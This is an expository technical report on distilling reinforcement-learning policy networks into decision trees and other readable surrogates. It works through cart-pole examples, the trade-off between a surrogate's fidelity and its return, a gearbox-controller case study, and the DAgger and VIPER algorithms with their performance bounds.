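# Distilled surrogate policies and the networks they stand for in reinforcement learning: performance, fidelity and safety guarantees

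## What a surrogate policy is and why one is made

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. The training produces a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. In most current systems the policy is a neural network with thousands of numerical parameters or far more, and nobody can tell from reading them what the network will do. A surrogate policy is a simpler rule, often a decision tree, that researchers train afterwards to imitate the network. They can read the tree, and they can prove properties of it more easily than of the network. Those findings may not hold for the network, and checking whether they do is harder than analysing the tree.

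### The vocabulary, on a cart and a pole

Cart-pole is the standard toy problem in reinforcement learning. A pole is hinged at its foot to a cart, and the policy has to keep it upright using two actions, pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. In the version described on the *Cart Pole* page of Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments, the state consists of four numbers: the cart's position, its velocity, the angle at which the pole leans, and how fast that angle is changing (the angular velocity). Every step brings a reward of 1. An episode, or single run, ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. The return is the total reward of an episode, so in cart-pole it is the number of steps the episode lasts. An older version of the task stops at 200 steps, which is why some published results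 have 200 as their maximum.

When a policy steers a physical or simulated system, engineers call it a controller. Some policies always give the same action in the same state, and others give a probability for each action. Many training algorithms estimate a Q-value for each pair of state and action, which is the return expected from taking that action and then following the policy. A deep Q-network is a neural network that learns these values, and its policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value.

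Policy and environment run in a closed loop, since each action changes the next state and the next state determines the next action. Two policies that start from the same position can therefore pass through quite different states. A good cart-pole policy spends nearly all its time close to upright, while a poor one soon reaches large tilts. The state distribution records how often each state occurs when a given policy is in charge. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, the paper that introduced the tree-distillation algorithm VIPER, define it for a policy π and an episode of T steps as

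$$d^{\pi}(s) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} d_t^{\pi}(s),$$

where $d_t^{\pi}(s)$ is the probability of being in state s at step t. The definition matters for surrogates because a tree may agree with the network in every state that the network visits, and then drift after one small error into states where nobody has compared the two.

### Why nobody can read the network

For control tasks such as cart-pole, Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, use what they call a standard network, with two layers of 64 neurons. With four inputs and two outputs, it has 4,610 parameters. The cart-pole network in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has 38,531.

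The computer multiplies the four state numbers by weights, adds the results, passes each sum through a fixed nonlinear function, repeats these steps in the next layer, and compares the final outputs to choose an action. Anyone can repeat this calculation for one state. But almost every weight contributes to the action in almost every state, and its effect depends on all the others. No single weight represents anything like "the pole leans left", and the list of weights doesn't show in which states the network pushes left.

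Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026) report in *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* that learned controllers for balancing wind power against the grid perform well in studies but rarely reach real wind farms, because they are black boxes. A market expert has to be able to justify each decision to the grid operator and the farm's owner.

### What a decision tree policy looks like

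A decision tree is a set of nested tests. One starts at the top node, compares one of the state's numbers with a threshold, goes left or right according to the result, and repeats this until reaching a leaf, which holds an action. The smallest tree that does anything has three nodes, one test and two leaves. For cart-pole it could read:

```
if the pole's angular velocity is below 0 (it is turning left):
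    push the cart left
otherwise:
    push the cart right
```

The push moves the cart back under the falling pole. Trees this small can be enough. Bastani and colleagues trained a network on a variant of cart-pole in which the cart also has to travel to the right, then distilled it into a three-node tree that earned the full return of 200. They report the tree's size and score but not the test it applies, so the rule above illustrates only the form of such a tree.

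The tree's performance depends a good deal on which number it tests. In Bytepawn's programming tutorial, *Solving the CartPole Reinforcement Learning problem with Pytorch*, a rule that uses only the angle lasts for 8% of the maximum time, compared with 4% for random pushes. The tutorial's next rule pushes left if the angle plus the angular velocity is below zero. Imperial College London's teaching page, *Why CartPole?*, likewise identifies reacting early to the angular velocity as the key to staying upright.

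Vos and Verwer print a four-leaf cart-pole tree that balances the pole, and they describe its four paths in words. In their description, the policy pushes left if the pole is leaning and turning left, right if it is leaning and turning right, and otherwise towards the side the pole is on. Taken literally, with every threshold at zero, this amounts to always pushing towards the side the pole leans to, which is the rule that failed in the tutorial. The tree's success therefore presumably depends on its exact thresholds, which the description leaves out. A summary of such a tree in words may be a different policy, even though anyone can follow the tree itself exactly.

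Larger trees are also harder to read. For a harder task, in which the pole starts hanging down and the cart has to swing it up, Vos and Verwer show a tree of 29 nodes. They concede that it may be too large to interpret completely, although readers can still study parts of it and notice, for instance, that its left and right halves mirror each other.

### Other kinds of surrogate

Decision trees are the most common type of surrogate. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) covers more than 250 papers published up to 2024. Of these, 34 build a surrogate of a policy, and 17 of those use decision trees. The alternatives differ in how they balance readability against flexibility.

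- Oblique trees test a weighted sum of several state numbers at each node, as the tutorial's better rule does, where an ordinary tree tests one.
- Soft trees weigh all the inputs at every node, follow both branches with some probability, and hold action probabilities at the leaves. Bruninx and colleagues consider the resulting filters hard to explain to end users.
- Trees with linear leaves, such as those in *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (2018), end in a small linear formula and not in a fixed value.
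- Programs combine conditions with arithmetic. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) contains one for cart-pole that predicts the pole's angle a moment ahead and corrects harder if the pole is falling outward, though it came from a search over programs and not from distillation.
- Formulas compute the action from the state in one expression. The cart-pole rule in *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees* (2020), derived from a black-box controller's data, is a single nonlinear inequality that makes no use of the cart's velocity.
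- Additive models, the choice of Bruninx and colleagues, add up one curve per input and a few terms for pairs of inputs, each of which fits on a plot.
- Graphs group similar states into nodes and draw the transitions between them. Saulières found nine surrogates of this kind.

### Three ways to an understandable controller

Engineers can try to understand a controller without distilling a surrogate. They can train a readable policy directly, without ever using a network, and Saulières counted 54 works that do so. They can also keep the network and explain its decisions one at a time, for example by estimating how much each input contributed to an action, or by finding the smallest change to the state that would have changed the action. These explanations help with individual decisions, but no number of them can support a claim about all states.

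The remaining way is distillation, the subject of this report. *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025) calls distillation offline when the original network is already trained and stays fixed, and the surrogate learns from a dataset that the network generates. The surrogate covers the whole policy, and one can also explain any single action by following the path to its leaf in the tree.

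One reason to distill a surrogate is that distillation works on almost any trained network. In its simplest form, it only requires running the network and recording states and actions, so the network's architecture and training method don't matter. Some algorithms need more than this. VIPER also uses Q-values, and Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) object in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* that VIPER must be able to query the network throughout, when sometimes only a fixed set of recordings is available.

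Another reason is that trees are hard to train by gradient descent, the usual method for networks. Gradient descent shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that improves the result. A slight shift in a tree's threshold usually changes no action in the data, and a slightly larger one flips an action outright, so there is no gradient to follow. Vos and Verwer describe two workarounds. Researchers either make the tree's splits gradual, train it, and then make the splits sharp again, which often makes it perform much worse, or they grow the tree branch by branch with no way to revise an early mistake. Vos and Verwer's own method trains trees directly. Imitation avoids the difficulty because the network has already done the trial and error. The tree only has to fit a table of states and the actions the network chose in them, and algorithms for fitting a tree to a table have existed since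 the 1980s.

The third reason is that trees are easier to verify. Testing runs a controller from a sample of starting states, whereas formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every state in a stated set, including the infinitely many that no test has tried. A common procedure is to write the behaviour of the environment, the policy, and the claim that something goes wrong as one logical formula, and to run a solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true. Any such values are a counterexample, a concrete situation in which the controller fails. If the solver shows that none exist, the property holds throughout the set. Trees suit this procedure because a few simple inequalities describe the region each leaf covers, so the policy enters the formula as a short list of cases. Bastani and colleagues applied it to a simplified game of Pong, in which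 a paddle must keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. Their 31-node tree had played perfectly in tests, yet the solver found a start near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and can miss the ball. A proof covers only the conditions written into its formula. For cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues proved that the pole stays up during the first ten steps, from starting values within 0.05 of zero, under a linear approximation of the physics.

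### The hypothesis behind distillation

Distillation rests on the hypothesis that networks outperform simpler models because they are easier to train, and that a simpler model could do as well if someone found the right one. Researchers therefore train a network to find a good policy, then fit a simpler model to imitate it.

The idea of copying is older than deep learning. In the 1990s researchers extracted if-then rules and trees from trained neural classifiers, and in the 2000s others compressed large collections of models into single small networks. As evidence for the hypothesis, Bastani and colleagues cite *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2013). On a speech-recognition task, a shallow network trained on the original labels had an error rate of 23.1%, against 21.9% for a deep network with about as many parameters. Ba and Caruana then trained a shallow network of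 the same size on the outputs of a stronger group of deep networks, and its error fell to 21.6%. A shallow network could therefore represent the better function, but training on the original labels had failed to find it. Ba and Caruana also point out that a perfect copy makes the same mistakes as the original.

In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) applied distillation to reinforcement learning. For efficiency, they trained much smaller networks to play Atari games at the level of the large ones, but the small networks were just as unreadable. Readable surrogates followed soon after. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) reports a user study in which participants had to work out which action a decision tree for the cart-pole task takes in a given state, and whether the tree treats left and right alike.

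Ba and Caruana's result is weaker evidence for trees than the citation suggests. Teacher and student were both neural networks, and the tasks were speech and image recognition, not control. A follow-up, *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (2016), also narrowed the claim. Shallow students without convolution (layers that apply the same small filter across the whole input) could not match deep convolutional teachers with the same number of parameters, although copying still produced good models with fewer layers than training on the original labels required. In control, how well trees can copy a network seems to depend on the task. Three nodes are enough for one version of cart-pole. In the wind-farm study, even a black-box student built from many trees left 28% of the variance in the network's actions unexplained, and a single tree three levels deep left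 55%.

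## Two purposes: explaining the network or replacing it

The tree in the wind-farm study imitates its network only roughly, and how much this matters depends on what the tree is for. An operator who wants to run the tree in place of the network cares about its reward, and a tree that acts differently may earn just as much. But such a tree is of little use to an expert who wants to predict what the network will do next. Researchers often present one surrogate as serving both purposes, although each needs its own measure of success.

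### The fidelity-accuracy dilemma

The conflict first came up in older work on extracting rules from neural classifiers. Researchers judged these rules by their fidelity to the network, accuracy on the task, consistency between training runs and readability. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, had reason to doubt these criteria because they didn't settle which of two configurations to prefer for an algorithm he had developed with colleagues. One configuration produced high fidelity and moderate accuracy, while the other produced moderate fidelity and high accuracy.

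Write N(x) for the network's answer to an input x, S(x) for the surrogate's answer and h(x) for the right answer. The loss ℓ is 0 when two answers match and at most 1 when they differ. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, which carries Zhou's problem over to reinforcement learning, defines the two measures on a test set X in this way:

$$\text{fidelity}(S) = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{x\in X}\,\ell\big(S(x), N(x)\big)$$

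$$\text{accuracy}(S) = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{x\in X}\,\ell\big(S(x), h(x)\big)$$

If all mismatches count equally, fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate agrees with the network, and accuracy is the share on which the surrogate is correct.

Suppose a network answers 90 of 100 inputs correctly. A tree with perfect fidelity repeats the network's ten errors, so its accuracy is 90%. If the tree corrected all ten instead, its accuracy would be 100% and its fidelity 90%. On each of those ten inputs, the tree can match the network or give the right answer but not both, so the two scores can't add up to more than 190%. A tree could reach 95% on each by copying five of the errors and correcting the other five.

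The two measures conflict only on the 10 inputs that the network gets wrong. On the other 90, any error by the tree lowers both scores. If a small tree has a fidelity of 70%, at least 20 of its 30 disagreements are on inputs that the network gets right, and correcting those raises both scores. The conflict matters only once the surrogate is good enough that the network's own mistakes account for much of the remaining disagreement.

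Zhou notes that several groups had extracted rules that were more accurate on new data than the network they came from, and that forcing full fidelity would have lowered the rules' accuracy to the network's level. He concluded that the field had confused two goals. Rule extraction *using* neural networks aims to produce an accurate and readable system, and the network is only a tool for getting it, so fidelity should not be a criterion. Rule extraction *for* neural networks aims to understand the network, so accuracy should not be a criterion.

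### The same choice for agents

In control problems, states have no labelled correct action, so Bewley replaces accuracy with the return the surrogate earns when it controls the agent. Two policies can earn the same return while behaving quite differently. Fidelity also becomes ambiguous, because it depends on which policy generates the sampled states.

Bewley separates two research directions that match Zhou's two goals. Researchers who build a white box (readable) agent want a high return. They use the network to build that agent and may discard it afterwards. Researchers who interpret a black box agent keep the network in charge and use the surrogate to study it, so they want fidelity. Bewley compares deploying such a surrogate to fielding sports analytics software in a soccer match. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) is a clear case of interpretation,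 since its method distills a tree to replicate the agent and then extracts a description of the agent's behaviour from the tree.

Experiments confirm that a surrogate with higher fidelity does not always perform better. In driving experiments that Bewley reports, medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes as the largest trees, although the largest matched the original driving policy on more than 99.9% of unseen test cases. Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, distilled networks that play Atari games. One of their trees agreed with its network in only 54.7% of states but still scored higher than the network. A logistic regression (a model that scores each action by a weighted sum of the inputs) performed poorly even though it agreed with another network in 82.9% of states.

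Their follow-up with a third author, *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), reports starker results on a simulated moon landing. A tree agreed with a deep Q-network in 78.0% of states and kept 45.6% of its return, while a logistic regression agreed in only 73.0% of states and earned 198.4% of the return. The regression's higher return is good news for someone who needs a controller, though it is less impressive than it sounds because *ReShap* counts the network among its weaker agents. It is a problem for someone who needs an explanation. The network does something that loses it about half the return within reach, and the regression doesn't do it, so a reader who studies the regression may never find the flaw. For this reason, Bewley calls a surrogate that generalises better than its network an actively bad result for interpretation.

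Qian and colleagues respond by treating return as the main measure and fidelity as a secondary diagnostic. That order is right for a replacement, but they also present their surrogates as a way to make the network's policy transparent, and for that purpose fidelity should come first. In their user study, fifty participants worked out which action a tree would take. This tests whether people can read the tree, but not whether reading it helps them predict the network.

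High fidelity doesn't guarantee a good replacement. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted simple surrogates to networks that predict numerical values. Some high-fidelity surrogates failed to reproduce the networks' gains over simpler models, and in several cases they did worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

### Whether one really has to choose

Laid out by premises, the argument runs as follows.

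1. The network makes mistakes.
2. Where it does, a surrogate can copy the network or do the task well, but not both.
3. No realistic use calls for a compromise between the two.
4. Researchers should therefore pick one measure and disregard the other.

When the network makes mistakes, no surrogate can score perfectly on both performance and fidelity, but it could still compromise between them. The advice to disregard one measure therefore depends on the further claim that such compromises are useless. Bewley makes this claim, holding that there is "no coherent halfway point".

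The choice between fidelity and accuracy matters less when the network is nearly perfect. If the network errs on one input in a thousand, a surrogate's fidelity and accuracy can add up to 199.9%, and for most purposes a faithful copy is also an accurate one. This is less reliable in control, where one wrong action in a critical state can lose most of the remaining return. A network that errs only in such states can perform badly despite a tiny error rate, and a faithful surrogate will repeat its errors.

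When a state has several equally good actions, a surrogate with a perfect return can still disagree with a perfect network. For example, when the cart-pole system is centred, upright and at rest, pushing left and pushing right are equally good by symmetry, so a tree may push left where the network pushes right and lose nothing. Bewley therefore exempts only a network that is a perfect and *unique* solution from the trade-off between return and fidelity. That exemption is narrower than it needs to be, because an exact copy of a perfect network is perfect on both measures, however many other solutions exist. Ties make return a poor guide to fidelity, but they don't create a trade-off between the two.

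The hardest case for Bewley's claim is a user who wants both an explanation and a replacement, such as a company that needs to audit its network and also needs a readable controller to fall back on when the network fails. A single tree serves this company worst in the situations where the network fails. A faithful tree would repeat the failure, while a tree that handled the situation well would mislead the auditor about what the network would have done. Distilling two trees from the same network avoids the problem but leaves the company with a second tree to read. The company could also ask for one tree with a minimum fidelity and a minimum return, together with a list of known states in which the tree and the network disagree. This request is coherent, so Bewley's claim goes too far, although he is right that neither score can replace the other.

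Fidelity and return can also work in sequence. *ORCAID* (2026) extracts rules from networks with continuous actions and scores their return and fidelity separately. It then mirrors some of the rules, so that a rule for one situation covers its mirror image, and overrides the network's decisions with the mirrored rules. A faithful rule describes how the network acts in the original situation, so if the override raises the return, the network was handling the mirrored situation worse than its behaviour in the original would suggest.

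### Rudin's objection to explaining at all

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) flatly rejects explaining a black-box model with a second model where the stakes are high. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell when it is wrong has no grounds to trust the explanation or the model. Rudin wants developers to build a readable model from the start. On this view, a distilled tree is an acceptable replacement for the network but a suspect explanation of it.

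Perfect fidelity is possible in some cases. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method that compiles a large collection of trees into one tree with identical outputs. This supports part of Rudin's argument, since anyone who has the single tree can discard the collection. But even the smallest identical tree may be too large to read, in which case people will still want an approximation.

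The worry about the unknown tenth is also less severe for policies than it sounds. For a decision already taken, a user with access to both the surrogate and the network can run them on the same state and see whether they choose the same action. Doubt remains about states that nobody has tried and about the network's reasons, which agreement on the action doesn't reveal.

Rudin's critics mostly answer that readable models may perform worse. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) gives the case for explaining a model after training, which is that it works for any model, so nobody has to sacrifice accuracy. Rudin calls the trade-off between readability and accuracy a myth, at least for data with meaningful features. Her best-known example is a list of three rules, based on age, sex and prior offences, that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used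 in American courts that takes more than 130 factors. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found that an additive model trained directly on its data did modestly worse than the black box. The black box ranked a random positive case above a random negative one with probability 0.917, against 0.900 for the additive model. The paper describes its results as leaning against Rudin without settling the matter. All of this evidence concerns prediction, where errors don't feed back into later inputs as they do in a closed loop.

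Rudin's argument is strongest as advice on what to build. Her policy proposal is milder than her paper's title. It would ban a black box for certain high-stakes decisions only where a readable model performs equally well, so some black boxes would stay in use. Someone would still have to examine those, along with networks that are already deployed. After an accident, investigators need to know what the network involved does, and they can't learn that from a better controller.

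### A gearbox controller

The automotive industry has a practical reason to prefer replacing the network. Its software safety standard, ISO 26262, makes no provision for machine learning, and engineers still write control logic as look-up tables, which they can inspect entry by entry. Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering*, used a network to produce such a table for the gear shifts of an automatic transmission. They had first tried to learn a table directly by reinforcement learning, but every entry had to converge separately, and they had to fix the cell boundaries by hand in advance.

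So they trained neural networks in a vehicle simulation, with a reward that penalised fuel use and deviation from a prescribed speed. The state consisted of vehicle speed, engine speed and accelerator position. They then queried each network on a uniform grid with 100 values per variable, a million states in all, and fitted trees of limited depth to its choices. To turn a tree into a table, they collected the thresholds it uses for each variable. If variable i has $N_i$ thresholds, the table has

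$$S = \prod_{i}(N_i + 1)$$

entries. One tree of depth 3 used two thresholds for vehicle speed, four for engine speed and one for the accelerator, which gives 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 entries. This is the half of the table for an accelerator position of at most 0.5, with the chosen gear in each cell:

| Engine speed (rpm) | Up to 20.45 km/h | 20.45 to 39.54 km/h | Above 39.54 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2091 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
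| 2091 to 3485 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 3485 to 3545 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 3545 to 3667 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Above 3667 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

On the standard American test cycle used for training, the network reached 46.50 miles per gallon, the tree 40.88, and the simulation's built-in shifting map, already optimised for fuel economy, 38.76. The network and the built-in map each left the permitted speed range eight times, within the limit of ten, and the tree never did. The tree kept only a little over a quarter of the network's gain in fuel economy over the built-in map, so it is a poor imitation of the network but would still be an improvement as a replacement for the map.

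Laflamme and colleagues chose this tree from those distilled from 34 networks because it was the smallest to beat the built-in map, so it doesn't represent the average tree of its size. Trees needed a depth of about 9 to match their networks reliably. On driving cycles not used to train the networks, trees of depth 3 generally had lower fuel economy and more variable results than the networks or deeper trees. All the tests were in simulation. The reward did not include comfort or wear, which probably matters because both the network and the tree shift gears much more often than the built-in map.

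Engineers can find and correct mistakes in a controller they can read. The entry in the bottom right corner of the table is 5, which means that the tree drops from eighth gear to fifth at high engine speed. It did so during the test cycle, while the network and the built-in map stayed in eighth. Laflamme and colleagues spotted the odd entry by reading the table, and they suggest that engineers change it to 8 and check whether the policy improves. The edit would also bring the table closer to the network, because the network did not make this mistake. If the network had made the same downshift, engineers would have had equally good reason to change the entry, but the change would have made the table a less faithful account of the network while improving it as a controller.

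## How a network is distilled into a tree

The gearbox engineers fitted their trees to a uniform grid of a million states. A grid is feasible with three state variables, but 100 values for each of eight variables would make 10¹⁶ states. Most methods therefore collect states by running a policy. They differ in which policy they run, how much weight they give each state, and what kind of tree they fit.

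### Plain imitation and covariate shift

The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which fits a tree to states and actions recorded while the network controls the agent. The usual fitting algorithm, CART (classification and regression trees), grows the tree from the top down. At each node it tries thresholds on every state variable, keeps the one that best separates the actions, and repeats this on each side of the split.

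The records come from the distribution of states the network visits, but once the tree is in control, its actions determine which states occur. Statisticians call this kind of mismatch between training inputs and later inputs covariate shift. In a closed loop, the tree's own errors cause the shift. If the tree pushes the cart the wrong way once, the pole may lean further than it ever did under the network. The records contain no examples of that tilt, so the tree's next action depends on where its thresholds happen to lie, and a second error becomes more likely.

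Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Let ε be the share of states, under the network's distribution, in which the surrogate chooses a different action, and suppose that no single step can cost more than 1. The performance gap, which is the network's return minus the surrogate's, then satisfies

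$$\text{gap} \le T^2\varepsilon$$

for an episode of T steps. An episode offers T occasions for an error, and each error can spoil up to T steps. In some tasks the cost really does grow with T². One example they cite is a model that predicts a sequence item by item, using each prediction as the input for the next. By the formula they quote, an error rate of 1% leads to about 29 wrong items in a sequence of 100, whereas errors that didn't affect each other would lead to one.

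The network's records also cover states unevenly. Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models*, observe that a network that balances a pole well produces mostly near-identical states around the upright position and few of the states that matter for a successful episode. It also avoids dangerous states altogether, so its records don't show what it would do there. A tree can therefore learn less about recovering from such states as the network improves.

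### DAgger: letting the surrogate drive

DAgger (dataset aggregation), the algorithm that Ross and colleagues proposed, collects the missing states by running the surrogate. The first round is plain imitation. From then on, the surrogate controls the system, and the network only labels each state that comes up with the action it would have taken. Researchers add these labelled states to the earlier ones, fit a new surrogate to them all, and repeat. At the end they keep the surrogate that performs best in validation. If an early tree lets the pole lean too far, the next tree's training data will include the network's response to a leaning pole.

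Ross and colleagues tested DAgger with a human driver as the expert in a racing game and a planning program as the expert in Super Mario Bros. A trained network suits the method better than a human because it can label any number of states with very little computation.

DAgger returns a single deterministic policy. Earlier remedies either trained a separate policy for every time step, which would mean 500 trees for a 500-step cart-pole episode, or returned a random mixture of policies. Neither would help a reader understand the policy.

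It also comes with a better bound. Let ε now be the share of disagreements under the *surrogate's* state distribution. Let u be the most that a single deviation can cost if the network takes over again straight afterwards. Then

$$\text{gap} \le u\,T\,\varepsilon.$$

To prove this, Ross and colleagues consider hybrid policies that follow the surrogate for the first t steps and the network for the rest. The hybrid is the network when t = 0 and the surrogate when t = T. Raising t by one changes which policy acts in a single step. The return can change only if the surrogate and the network disagree in that step, and then it falls by at most u. They disagree Tε times per episode on average, so the total loss is at most uTε.

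Whether this improves on T²ε depends on u. If the network can recover from a wrong action within a few steps, u doesn't grow with the length of the episode, and the gap grows only in proportion to T. But if the task has critical states like those in cart-pole, where letting the pole fall loses all the remaining reward, u grows with T. It can be as large as T, and the bound is then no better than the one for plain imitation.

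### VIPER: counting what an error costs

DAgger treats all disagreements alike, even though most cost little and a few are disastrous. A network trained with Q-values contains the information needed to tell them apart. Bastani and colleagues use it to define the loss of a surrogate π in state s at step t as

$$\ell_t(s,\pi) = V_t^{*}(s) - Q_t^{*}(s,\pi(s)).$$

V* is the return from state s onwards if the network chooses every action. Q* is the return if the surrogate chooses the action in s and the network chooses all the later ones. The loss is V* minus Q*, the drop in return from using the surrogate for that one action.

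Added up over the states that the surrogate itself passes through, these prices equal the performance gap exactly:

$$\text{gap} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_t^{\pi}}\big[\ell_t(s,\pi)\big].$$

This follows from adding up the losses over one episode of the surrogate, which passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. By definition, Q* at step t is the reward in sₜ plus the expected value V* of the next state. On average, the loss at step t is therefore V* of the current state, minus V* of the next state, minus the reward. Every intermediate V* is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The value after the last step is zero, so the total loss is on average V* of the starting state, which is the network's return, minus the sum of the rewards, which is the surrogate's return.

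The loss is negative wherever the surrogate's action is better than the network's. If these negative losses outweigh the positive ones, the gap is also negative, and the tree outperforms the network it was distilled from.

CART is not designed to minimise such a loss, so Bastani and colleagues replace it with an upper limit that doesn't depend on what the tree does:

$$\tilde\ell_t(s) = V_t^{*}(s) - \min_a Q_t^{*}(s,a).$$

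This is the return lost by taking the worst action available in s, and it is used as the state's weight. DAgger with this weighting is called Q-DAgger. VIPER is the version for trees, and it assumes that the Q-values don't depend on the time step. It works as follows.

1. Run the network for M episodes and record each state with the network's action.
2. Draw a new training set from all the records, choosing each state with a probability proportional to its weight.
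3. Fit a tree to the new set with CART.
4. Run the tree for M episodes, label the states it passes through with the network's actions, and add them to the records.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are N trees.
6. Test the trees and keep the one with the highest return.

Because step 2 resamples the states, CART can be used unchanged. A state where the worst action lowers the return by 50 appears, on average, 50 times as often as one where it lowers the return by 1. A state where all actions are equally good has zero weight and drops out, so the tree may choose any action there, which doesn't affect the return but can reduce fidelity.

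Networks trained by policy gradients, which adjust the action probabilities directly, have no Q-values, so VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability instead. The weight then measures how low a probability the network gives its least likely action, which may not correspond to how much the return depends on the choice of action.

### What the two bounds are worth

Bastani and colleagues prove that the gap for Q-DAgger is at most Tε plus a term that hardly grows with T, compared with uTε for DAgger. In DAgger's bound, ε is a rate of disagreement, whereas Q-DAgger's ε weights each disagreement and so already includes a factor like u, as they acknowledge.

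Suppose an episode of cart-pole has 200 steps, u is 200, and the tree disagrees with the network in 1% of states, or twice per episode. DAgger's bound is then 200 × 200 × 0.01 = 400, which is useless because it is twice the maximum return. If both disagreements fall in states where even the worst push lowers the return by no more than 1, the weighted ε is at most 0.01 and Q-DAgger's bound is at most 2. If they fall in states where the worst push lowers the return by 150, the weighted ε is 1.5 and the bound is 300, which also exceeds the maximum return. Q-DAgger's bound is therefore useful here only if the tree is accurate in the critical states, while DAgger's is 400 wherever the disagreements fall.

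An artificial example shows how the two ways of counting differ. States numbered −k to k form a corridor, and the agent starts at 0. With k = 9, an episode has T = 3(k + 1) = 30 steps. The right end, state 9, gives a reward of T − α, which is 29.5 for α = 0.5. The left end, state −9, gives none, but from state −8 the agent can step down to an exit with a reward of 30. The network's policy takes the agent left to −8 and down to this exit. The surrogate has to be one of two very simple policies.

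| | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that differ from the network's | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Summed loss | 30 | 0.5 |
| Return | 0 | 29.5 |

The policy that always goes left copies the network until state −8, where it walks past the exit and loses all the reward. The policy that always goes right disagrees with the network at almost every step, but it loses no reward in states 0 to 7, because there is still time to turn round and reach the exit. Only the last step, from 8 to 9, loses 0.5. Minimising disagreements therefore selects the worthless policy, while minimising the loss selects the nearly optimal one. However, the nearly optimal policy is useless as an explanation of the network, because it heads in the opposite direction.

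The example supports the exact loss better than it supports VIPER's weights. Bastani and colleagues specify that attempting an unavailable action ends the episode, and stepping down is possible only in state −8. So in every state from −8 to 8, some action loses the full 30, and all these states have the same weight. The weighted disagreements come to 30 for always going left and 270 for always going right, so the weighting would favour always going left, which is the worthless policy. Weighting by the worst action helps when states differ in how much a mistake can lose, but not when what matters is which wrong action the policy takes.

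VIPER also lacks Q-DAgger's guarantee. The proof requires a no-regret learner, a procedure whose average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Refitting to all the data so far has this property if the loss is strongly convex in the policy's parameters (bowl-shaped with a single lowest point). A tree's loss changes in jumps and isn't convex, and Bastani and colleagues state that no online learning algorithm offers the required guarantee for trees. VIPER follows the same procedure as a heuristic, so its best tree isn't guaranteed to come close to the best tree of that size. The equation for the gap still holds, as it does for any policy, but it only accounts for the losses of a finished tree.

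Even for Q-DAgger, the theory is far from practice. The number of rounds the theory requires grows with T² times the square of the largest possible loss. If T and the largest possible loss are both 200, that is 1.6 billion rounds before constants and logarithmic factors. Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of ten games each for the Atari game Pong.

The evidence for VIPER is therefore experimental. For each score in Pong, Bastani and colleagues looked for the smallest tree that reached it:

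| Score (maximum 21) | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

They attribute the difference to VIPER's accuracy in critical states, which is plausible, although they made this comparison on only one game. A tree of 769 nodes is still too large to understand at a glance, but its smaller size speeds up automatic checks about tenfold. The experiment also shows that the two policies can take different inputs. The network played from screen images, while the tree received seven numbers extracted from them, such as the position and velocity of the ball.

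### Other ways to price an error

VIPER's weights don't distinguish a slightly wrong action from a disastrous one. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) uses the loss of every action to fit the tree. This loss is −A(s,a), where A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) is the advantage, and it equals VIPER's exact loss. For each node, the algorithm sums each action's loss over all the states that reach the node, then looks for splits that give one action a clearly lower total than the others on each side.

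Minimising the cost alone often doesn't determine which split to choose. If the same action has the lowest cost on both sides of every possible split, no split lowers the total cost, and the choice is arbitrary. Li and colleagues therefore compare splits by the entropy of the costs, which measures how evenly the costs are spread over the actions and still differs between splits in such cases.

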